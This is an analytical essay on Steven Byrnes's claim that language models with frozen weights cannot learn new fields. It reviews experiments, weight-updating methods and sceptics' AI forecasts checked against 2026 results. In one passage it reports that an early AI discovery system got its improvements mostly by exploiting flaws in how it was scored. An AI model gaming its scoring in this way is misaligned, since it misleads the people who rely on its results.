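Training each new model on its predecessor's checked solutions would change the weights, but only once per version. In March 2026 Byrnes published a separate argument about how much a model can learn while its weights stay the same.

Because the weights are fixed, only the context window changes from one conversation to the next. The context window is the text that the model takes into account when it predicts a token. It holds the user's request, any documents that came with it, and everything the model has written so far. To produce one token, a computer passes this text through the model's layers in order, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers produce are called activations. The computer then adds the new token to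 the text and starts the next pass with the same weights.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book, but nothing in it is stored in the model's weights, so the model loses whatever it learned in a conversation once the conversation ends.

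### What Byrnes means by "real" continual learning

Byrnes is worried that language models fail to build new knowledge. He thinks that people who discuss continual learning often take the problem to be forgetfulness instead. They propose longer context windows, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has, or better systems of notes. Byrnes's examples of learners that do build new knowledge are AlphaZero, the "deep Q network" that learned Atari games in 2013, and the human brain. Each has a rule for choosing what to do now and at least one other rule that permanently changes the weights so that later choices are better. Such learners can start out knowing nothing and become experts, building on earlier lessons and finding strategies that nobody showed them.

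Byrnes illustrates the difference with Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers). Grog looks up the safe energy for a pulsed laser, but he has no idea what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was useful. Language models have already learned about lasers, but Byrnes thinks a model would be in Grog's position in a field that nobody has invented yet. So would a person from today who woke up in 2100, but that person, unlike the model, could learn the new field by studying.

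The March argument is about whether a model could pick up this ability by imitation. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move of a deep Q network as the network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays on. The original network would have kept improving for another ten million moves, because every step changed its weights. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving, because it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations alone, which means running one large learning algorithm inside another.

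An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would, with enough data, find the program of the learner it was imitating. Training a real transformer can only find the transformer that comes closest to that learner. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning lead to is to carry them out with code that changes the weights, and that a system doing this is no longer doing imitation learning.

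A commenter pointed out that this reasoning has little to do with imitation. A network with D layers can carry out at most about D successive learning updates in one pass, regardless of its context length or how it was trained. Byrnes accepts this broader claim, which also covers RLVR, and says it is what his argument really supports.

Some researchers think they have already built counterexamples through "algorithm distillation", in which they train a transformer on records of another system's learning. They report that the transformer learns how to learn. Byrnes, who has read three such papers, thinks the idea doesn't work. He compares it to watching a friend spend an hour discovering how to beat a video game boss, then beating it himself in five minutes. He would have learned the trick without learning how to discover tricks. A proper test would train the transformer only on records from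 when the other system still performed badly, then check whether the transformer went on to overtake it. A commenter who had offered one paper as a counterexample conceded, after rereading a graph, that it did not show this. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of learning on a simple gambling problem and found that it kept learning until step 100. That result is encouraging, but the task is very far from developing a new field of science.

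### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and can reason in writing with no limit on length. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not answer hard questions whose answers are not stated directly in the books, or develop the subject any further.

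His reason is that the concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can represent a way of transforming vectors. Multiplying two matrices combines two transformations, and an eigenvector is a vector that a transformation only rescales. A typical sentence in the textbook connects one of these ideas to another, so it is "gobbledygook" to a reader who knows neither. To use a sentence about eigenvectors, the model would have to work out what matrices are and then what multiplying by one does, all within a single forward pass, and each step uses some of the layers. If the layers run out before it understands the sentence, the token it writes is unlikely to help. The weights do not change between passes, so the textbook is just as baffling on the next pass, and so are the model's own notes.

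A person with the same books and a notepad would also be lost at first, but after a few weeks the sentences would begin to make sense because her brain would have changed. Byrnes thinks the notes are incidental. If she could send them back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks of study. He also doubts that the model would benefit from the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century.

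His evidence from existing models is indirect. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. This evidence fits his theory, but it also fits a milder one in which learning from context works but is less reliable than training.

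According to Byrnes, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, and no exact version seems to have appeared since. But in 2026, three groups trained models on restricted text and tested them on the material excluded from it.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931. They tested a series of models trained on such text on Python programming problems, with a few Python functions in the context window as examples and 100 attempts per problem. The models improved slowly with size but did far worse than equivalent models trained on the web. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The best-looking one decoded a cipher, and the model wrote it by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

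Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to Byrnes's in *LittleLearner*. They removed everything above the fifth grade of American elementary school from the training text of a 5-billion-parameter model. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade mathematics problems as a control model trained the same way on unfiltered text. Putting examples in the context window helped with material at or near the elementary level, but not far beyond it.

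Byrnes would have predicted that. But Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, and it helped only modestly on the harder material, even when the practice questions included it. Frozen weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may have been too small, or too poorly prepared, to learn eighth-grade mathematics by either method. An informative experiment would compare putting a textbook in the context window with training the same model on that textbook.

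*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) makes a somewhat similar comparison on a tiny scale. The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on sums of single-digit numbers in which zero never appeared, except as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models could not handle zero in tests. Further training on tens or hundreds of examples improved them substantially, and models that had first learned English needed about half as many. When the researchers left out a different digit, the models coped without extra training, so zero was a harder idea. Changing the weights succeeded where fixed weights had failed, as Byrnes would expect. But nobody had explained zero to the models, so they had to invent the concept, which is harder than reading about it.

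These results tend to support Byrnes. But the best objection to his argument is about a large model that has learned to reason at length and is then given a whole textbook to work through, and none of the results comes from such a model.

### Whether written reasoning removes the limit

A commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail the experiment, but objected that scaling them up might be enough to change the result.

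In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. When the model processes token 72, its fourth layer cannot use anything the seventh layer computed at token 12. This limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence in a single pass. Writing removes the limit because the model can output the top layers' results as words, which the bottom layers process on later passes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform a million layer-steps in sequence.

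A model also stores activations from earlier text and can reuse them on later passes. Suppose it works out what a matrix is and writes out a clear explanation. The early layers process the explanation, and the activations at its final full stop may then hold a compact representation of the new concept, which later passes can use. The commenter argued that, for a later pass, stored activations are not much different in principle from updated weights.

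Reinforcement learning could improve the process by rewarding a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, with analogies to things it already knows. It could also teach the model to notice when an explanation has not worked and try another. The commenter admitted this would be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra, which consists mostly of a handful of important contributions.

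Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning is only more text. The textbooks probably already say that a matrix can be thought of as a linear transformation, and reading that sentence in a book doesn't solve the model's problem. Byrnes treats the books and the reasoning as one "extended textbook", which the model must make sense of from scratch on each pass. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model with no previous exposure to linear algebra.

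That is a claim about every possible text, and Byrnes does not prove it. He also allows that a model could in principle do anything through its context window, by following the steps of another program without understanding them, though he finds this unrealistic. So once a model can write, the serial limit no longer makes the task impossible, and Byrnes is only predicting that working through text will be hopelessly inefficient. Whether it is depends on how many layers it takes to unpack a new concept from a good explanation, which nobody has measured. A commenter who found Byrnes convincing imagined room for about ten such steps in a pass. In that case a clever explanation might be enough for eigenvectors but not for a subject that builds on them, whereas if there were room for only two steps, Byrnes would be right about nearly everything.

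Another reader worried that the argument would have looked just as strong ten years earlier against things that models now do. Writing software for eight hours in an unfamiliar codebase involves some learning, and a sceptic might well have ruled it out. Byrnes replied that it involves no learning for a language model, because a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but if every success counts as recombination, no success on ordinary tasks could count against him. This is the main reason to run the linear algebra experiment, where the researchers would know what the model had not seen.

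The objector also argued that automating AI research may not require learning this deep. Statistics, machine learning and the engineering of fast programs already have well-developed concepts, which the models learned in training. If many improvements can still be found using those concepts, language models could greatly speed up AI research and still fail the linear algebra test. Byrnes could then be right about the thought experiment, but people could still draw the wrong conclusion from it about how soon AGI will come.

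### Memory through notes

Developers already give models a substitute for lasting memory by having them write things down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this will be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short "memories" that stay in its context window permanently, along with longer documentation that it can look up. In the post's example, a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it can run for 50 days before the other half fills up. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them.

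According to the post, such notes work only moderately well so far because models are not good at judging what information a fresh copy of themselves would need. Developers could train this skill directly by scoring a model on how well later copies perform with its notes, mostly on similar tasks but sometimes on unrelated ones, and by penalizing longer notes.

This is a good answer to forgetfulness, since an AI that answers a company's telephones can read what it needs to know about the company's products and habits. But it doesn't answer Grog, as the post acknowledges in saying that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next generation of models. The post also discusses the possibility of the 50 days between generations shrinking to a day or an hour, at which point the process would be hard to tell apart from continual learning. The frequent retraining, not the notes, would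 then meet Byrnes's standard.

### Putting what a model reads into its weights

Sakana's Doc-to-LoRA makes a lasting change to a language model in less than a second. It speeds up an older method called context distillation, which uses two copies of a model, a teacher with a document in its context window and a student without it. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student answers questions about the document as the teacher does.

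The adjustment is a LoRA adapter, a small correction to some of the model's weights. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is W + αBA, where B and A are two thin tables and α is a scaling factor. Fully retraining a 2,304 by 9,216 table would set about 21 million numbers, while two thin tables of width eight have about 92,000 in total. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network on a large collection of documents to predict the adapter for a new document in a single pass.

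They tested it mainly on a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. On questions about short passages, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in front of it. Ordinary distillation scored lower and took more than 100 seconds per passage. On one set of long documents, the adapted model reached about 86% of the comparison score, but on two others it reached only about half. In an artificial test, it could recall a number hidden in 40,000 tokens of text, five times what fits in its context window.

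The adapters also interfered with the model's existing knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues loaded only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into the weights, the model's score on unrelated questions was less than half what it was with the same sentence in the prompt. They suggest that the second network had become specialized for questions about the document, and that adding unrelated questions to its training might help.

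Byrnes called the ideas behind Doc-to-LoRA "cool", but said that they did not amount to "real" continual learning. The method's design supports him, because it trains the student to match a teacher that has only read the document in its context window. If the teacher cannot understand a linear algebra textbook, the student will learn to reproduce its confusion. The method also processes the pieces of a long document separately and then joins the corrections together, so the model does not read chapter two with chapter one already in its weights. Someone could change the method so that the model absorbs each chapter before reading the next. The model would then start each later chapter with more of the subject in its weights, which might get around the limit on serial steps.

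Work later in the year extended the method without settling this. *Internalizer* (2026), from October, describes adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target. With a document of up to 4,096 tokens in its weights and nothing in its context window, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. This test measures recitation, and the method had yet to be tested on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026), from November, is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because an agent repeatedly updates its weights while it works. The lessons can accumulate, but they come from a supervisor's comments.

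The more conventional approach is to fine-tune a model periodically on what it has recently done. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. VentureBeat reports that a technique from MIT, self-distillation fine-tuning, lets one model learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. This technique also starts from what the model can do with demonstrations in its context window, so it may have the same limit as Doc-to-LoRA.

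Some researchers have changed the network itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design in which one part of the network adjusts its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising. A successor called Hope has several parts that update at different speeds. In one experiment, researchers applied the idea to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had it learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written text. An ordinary model lost the first language when it started on the second, but the modified one kept nearly all of it. The experiment shows lasting learning in a pretrained language model, though learning grammar and vocabulary is not the same as developing a new science. Offering this kind of learning to customers is expensive, because companies save money by serving many users with one shared set of weights.

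### What success would change

If one of these methods eventually let a model spend months mastering a field absent from its training, Byrnes's claim about imitation would still hold, because the learning would come from the code that gathers data and updates the weights. He has said so, and he would count even a model that repeatedly trains on its own reasoning as a real continual learner. But the argument would no longer be a reason to expect that AGI needs a new paradigm, because Byrnes's definition of a language model covers such a system. Safety tests that assume fixed weights would also become less reliable.

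Byrnes warned readers of the March post not to infer from it that language models can't reach superintelligence. That conclusion also requires the premise that no closed system of language models can invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights. He believes this premise but has said little in public to support it. A commenter asked him why such a system should fail, given that a recent one had made mathematical progress with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed, but otherwise declined to argue, adding "Time will tell!"

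One dissent comes from a commenter, probably Cole Wyeth, who used to argue Byrnes's side. The commenter claimed to have been one of the most prolific advocates of the view that learning in the context window, without weight updates, will not be enough. The commenter still holds this view, but wrote that its naive implications "have overall harmed my predictive performance", and now weakly prefers to bet that small modifications will be enough for continual learning, such as somewhat cleverer periodic fine-tuning or training a model on its own reasoning.

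The two also had a less important disagreement about imitation. The commenter thought that a system which could already learn continually might improve by imitating a better learner. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if programmers first wrote down a family of learning algorithms and used imitation only to choose among them. He doubts that a search could find a good algorithm without such a family to choose from. Even ambitious automated searches, he says, choose among possibilities that take only about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the code of a learning algorithm contains.

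One person's forecasting record is weak evidence, and the commenter did not say which predictions had gone wrong. They may have been about what models could do without lasting learning, in which case the commenter overestimated how many tasks need it. The bet on small modifications is a stronger claim, and the methods it relies on so far have taught models documents, skills and languages, but not a field that people had yet to invent.

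## How the view has fared against results since 2025

By December 2026, most of the sceptics' forecasts that could be checked had failed. Those that haven't failed mostly concern the 2030s or depend on what counts as a new idea. Ruthenis made the longest list of forecasts, in *A Bear Case*, and Wyeth bet money on one of his.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Models will probably beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | Failed: it took until September 2026 |
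| Ruthenis, March 2025 | GPT-5 and its successors will bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks | Failed in mathematics and programming |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Failed in mathematics |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Longer reasoning will not lead to "math being solved" | Holds, on a strict reading |
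| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check | Undecided |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Language models will be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | Too early to judge |
| Wyeth, 2025 | Measurements of task length will expose recent progress as illusory before they reach eight hours | Failed in February 2026 |
| Byrnes, June 2025 | No language model will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year without human help | Not refuted, but too early to judge |

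Ruthenis missed on FrontierMath because he expected too much of the models. He thought the benchmark was "not that difficult", though he allowed that it might hold out for years. Epoch AI, which runs it, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Nobody can score the forecast about GPT-5 and its successors literally, because it described models trained with 1,000 and 10,000 times more computation, and OpenAI's version numbers don't track computation. But Ruthenis also wrote that these models would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting", which is hard to defend after what happened in mathematics.

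### Task length and large software projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Ruthenis had criticised the measure because its tasks were unrealistically tidy.

Wyeth expected the trend to break. He suspected in 2025 that much of the recent progress was illusory, because companies were fitting their models to benchmarks, and he trusted METR to reveal this before the horizon reached eight hours. He thought longer tasks would require a model to build a sophisticated understanding of the problem. *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a forum post apparently by Wyeth, admits to making the prediction "perhaps a little too stridently" and invites readers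 to bet on it.

Kokotajlo easily won a bet against Wyeth. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. Her January forecasts for software in 2026 already looked much too conservative. *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts the Economy More Than ASI* puts the same model's horizon at more than 14 hours, and the discussion under it includes the best reasons for doubt. The newest models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, which made the estimate noisy, and the horizon at 80% reliability was only about an hour.

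Wyeth admitted mistakes instead of making these excuses. He had already written in late 2025 that his model of language models "does not seem to hold up very well", because he had underestimated how far step-by-step reasoning could go and how well reinforcement learning would work on transformers. After losing the bet, he thought very short timelines were more likely than not and began moving to research that could produce results sooner. He still claimed some success for secondary predictions, including that companies would struggle to get models to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

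Wyeth also thought that optimism had corrupted his reasoning and kept him from seeing the AI companies as competent adversaries. Ruthenis had argued the reverse in *A Bear Case*, saying that people who fear AGI don't want language models to reach it, so they overcorrect for wishful thinking and believe too much hype. A commenter answered that everyone wants vindication, including people who predict doom. Wyeth's case suggests that people can also go too far in correcting for the bias Ruthenis described.

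Results on large software tasks were a bigger surprise than the METR score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on large, easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four, and thinks more than 100 is plausible. A factor of 20 would turn a score of 12 hours into 240 hours, or six working weeks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes one such project, in which Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days. Ruthenis had written in March 2025 that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, and that bigger models were not helping much.

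But the same evidence supports his forecast about easy checking. Redwood Research also reports that the horizon is shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks. So the models do best on big jobs with an automatic check, worse on METR's tidy tasks and worst on ordinary work. Translating a program is close to ideal for them, because the old version supplies the correct output for any input. Ruthenis also expected most productivity gains to come from senior engineers directing AI models, which describes the Bun project well.

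### Easy questions that models still miss

*A Bear Case* suggests that language models are competent only at scattered points. If so, a model might manage one task and fail a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second.

Kelly and colleagues tested something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%.

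That drop is weaker evidence for Ruthenis than it looks. A model with no gaps in its knowledge that slipped at random on 3% of its answers would get five in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97^5). The questions also came from a pool of ones that some model had already got wrong, so the exam was designed to target weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. Misreading pictures would matter in a robot or an office assistant, but Byrnes's claim is about working out new ideas over a long time, which a person with poor eyesight can do.

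### The mathematical results of 2026

Ruthenis dismissed the early reports of AI discoveries as flawed. In one case, most of the supposed improvements came from the system exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In another, scientists had picked a problem on which they already knew there was an easy discovery to make, and had then chosen the right hypothesis from the AI's list. He considered picking such a problem about 90% of the work. He expected later reports to have similar flaws.

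In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

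In October, OpenAI published hundreds of papers at once that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 were roughly 9% of the total. Ruthenis's objection that scientists chose a problem they knew to be easy doesn't apply to so many problems. But people had posed all 4,000 and judged them worth solving.

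On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that a day later independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

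On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

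People other than sceptics of language models were surprised too. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. According to Williams, Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that only a week before the proof appeared, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

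Ruthenis had written that if mathematics was "solved", he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics is not fully solved when a model makes progress on only 9% of the problems it is given. But the 2026 results go far enough in that direction that his other forecasts deserve much less confidence than they did when he made them.

### New concepts or new combinations

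The sceptics care more about what solving a problem requires than about how hard it is. In a 2025 discussion among readers of Wyeth's posts, one sceptic predicted that language models might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures but not for coming up with new mathematical concepts. Benson-Tilsen makes the same distinction. He considers inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting a much more specific achievement than proving something new, and fairly strong evidence of general intelligence.

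The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test. Williams quotes Tao, in March 2026, saying mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were "pretty sure" that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Inventing a new type of mathematics would be the kind of achievement that sceptics think is beyond language models. A new connection could be a combination of known ideas, though finding it might still take great ingenuity.

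Most assessments of the earlier results conclude that the models combined existing mathematics. Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the solution to the unit distance problem used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. In August 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. That month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* rated AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By November 2026, that judgement was hard to maintain, at least for proving theorems.

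In July 2026, Byrnes made a claim about the results that later ones could contradict. He said that what a mathematician learns from studying an AI's proof fits immediately into what they already know, like a stranger's name, and that they do not acquire new concepts as the teenager in his comparison did over many years. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance result. He conceded that mathematicians were still puzzled about how models had found some other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, and he believed the company had not released the model's reasoning for that one.

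The Riemann proof does not fit his description. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for work on formal proof, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

An unreadable proof may contain new ideas, or it may consist of millions of ordinary steps that nobody has organised. Williams writes that this proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it offers ideas useful elsewhere. If Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, holds up and uses only familiar ideas, it will show that the hypothesis could be proved without new concepts. Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

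It is also unclear how much of the Riemann proof came from Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more before that. Quanta Magazine observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. METR's *Q* (2026) had warned in August that even when a prompt contains no expert knowledge, people may have contributed expertise by choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer. One of its examples was an earlier Anthropic attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. That attempt did not produce a proof and the later one with a professional mathematician did, but Claude may also have improved in between.

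The invariant subspace paper is easier to assess because it is five pages long and a specialist can read it in an afternoon. Its brevity fits Byrnes's description better, but short proofs can contain new concepts. Cantor's diagonal argument takes less than a page, and it changed mathematics by showing that some infinite sets are larger than others.

### The billion-dollar company

No language model has passed the test that Byrnes set in June 2025. This is weak evidence for him. Even the fastest-growing companies usually need more than a year to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, so a model that became capable of it in the autumn of 2026 could not have shown it by December. Many LLM-focused researchers did not expect a model to pass by then either.

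The test is more useful for explaining what Byrnes means by AGI than for giving early warning. By the time anyone could confirm that a model had passed, AI capable of running large parts of the economy would already exist. A better test would measure the missing ability at a smaller scale. For instance, an AI could start an unfamiliar business with a few thousand dollars and have to keep it running for six months without anyone assigning it tasks. A single success would not refute Byrnes, but repeated success in very different kinds of business would make his position much harder to maintain.

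Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding, which is close to what the sceptics describe. Yudkowsky, who finds the proof alarming, expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most decisions in a new company, though, are difficult to test until long after someone has made them.

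### Whether the view can be refuted

Byrnes admits that it is tricky to derive predictions about future language models from the limit he believes they have. He is confident that they will never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but nobody can use that prediction to test his view in the next few years.

Other sceptics have had the same trouble. When Benson-Tilsen was asked for something specific that language models would not do soon, he said they would not understand things deeply enough to find new analogies or to reshape an idea in light of new facts. He added that if someone showed him a model making an analogy, he wouldn't care without more context. When Ruthenis listed the observations that would change his mind, a reader complained that they amounted to waiting until language models were already AGI. Another commenter defended the list, arguing that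 researchers had often thought a task required general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter did with chess, and then seen a narrow program do it. The commenter concluded that only tests very close to AGI were still worth using, and accepted that nobody might know AGI was imminent until the last moment.

A commenter in 2025, probably Ruthenis, expected METR's horizon to pass eight hours by 2027 and perhaps by early 2026, so Wyeth's failed forecast does not count against this version of the view. The commenter thought that language models would keep improving in the areas where they were already improving, and guessed that computing power and data would run out before the models could do month-long tasks. The commenter also thought that even a model that could do a year-long task might not be AGI, because it might still be combining solutions that people had already found.

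Another objector asked why anyone would define AGI by a system's internal workings when its abilities are what make it dangerous. The reply, probably also from Ruthenis, compared language models to an approximation of a mathematical function, which may match the function closely in one region and diverge elsewhere. If language models only approximate general intelligence, they should remain unable to enter new fields without a person guiding them, and their task horizon should stay on its existing trend. Kokotajlo expects the trend to steepen as models acquire general skills. The early 2026 scores fit his expectation better, but they were also the noisiest.

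Wyeth made a precise forecast, it failed, and he changed his mind. The forecast relied on a theory that language models lack some ability and an assumption that tasks of more than eight hours require it. The result shows that the theory and the assumption can't both be true, but a sceptic can keep the theory by giving up the assumption. Each time sceptics do this, though, the theory rules out fewer tasks, and it gets harder to see why the missing ability should matter so much.

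Evidence can also count against a theory without refuting it. In 2025 Ruthenis thought his view was about 80% likely to be right. Suppose that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 had a 2% chance if he was right and a 10% chance if he was wrong. After the proof, the probability that he was right should fall to 44%. The 2% and 10% are made up, and a sceptic could argue that the proof was equally likely either way, because computers can check mathematics. Someone who argued this before the proof can keep the same confidence in the view, but Wyeth could not have done the same, because in 2025 he had treated the scarcity of good mathematical discoveries by AI as evidence for his position.

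Byrnes's theory is too imprecise for this calculation. He has good reasons for keeping the details private, but because nobody wrote down the theory's predictions, neither the 2026 results nor the continued absence of an AI-run company can confirm it. People who don't know his private arguments therefore have little reason to share his confidence that language models will never reach AGI.

Benson-Tilsen says he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from language models' reasoning and using them in further theory, though he can imagine explanations that would make it less so. This could happen fairly soon. Mathematicians expect to spend months working through the Riemann proof, and McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that the field will put more effort into such work, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". If they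 find concepts there that Alpöge did not supply and that other mathematicians adopt, the sceptics will lose the distinction they rely on most.

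## The case for a different and more efficient kind of AI

Even if language models can never develop new concepts as people do, that doesn't show that another kind of AI could. Byrnes argues separately that people could build such an AI, and he has published much more of this argument than of his case against language models.

### One brain design

People farm, do science and fly to the moon without help from anyone more intelligent. They do it all with roughly one brain design, which evolved on the African savannah, where none of those skills was any use. The design must be fairly compact to fit in the genome. Byrnes attributes most of these abilities to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, which start out more or less random and all learn in the same way. Neuroscientists have dozens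 of conflicting theories of how the units work. If one of these theories were correct and complete, he argues, a programmer could turn it into software that did science and ran companies, but the simulations so far are only toy models. He concludes that there is a very powerful learning method that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes calls this method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks that language models lack it and that companies are compensating with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects a different kind of AI that could learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot as a person does, by trying it and improving within hours. Such an AI would not need new software for each kind of robot. Economists tend to assume that people will have to develop that software, and many LLM-focused researchers assume that AI will develop it.

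One commenter thought this made little practical difference if an AI could quickly and cheaply build itself a training programme for a skill that a person would pick up directly. Byrnes replied that, to teach an AI to run a restaurant, LLM-focused researchers would probably suggest collecting the emails and files of many successful owners, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn that way, and the records may not exist for a new kind of business.

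People can obviously do these things, but they never start from nothing. The founder of a rocket company relies on centuries of physics. Byrnes's best example of people creating something they did not inherit is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed without a grammatical language to copy. He says a language model trained on text without grammar would never produce grammar. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the children could talk to one another. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel found that neural networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world invented a simple language.

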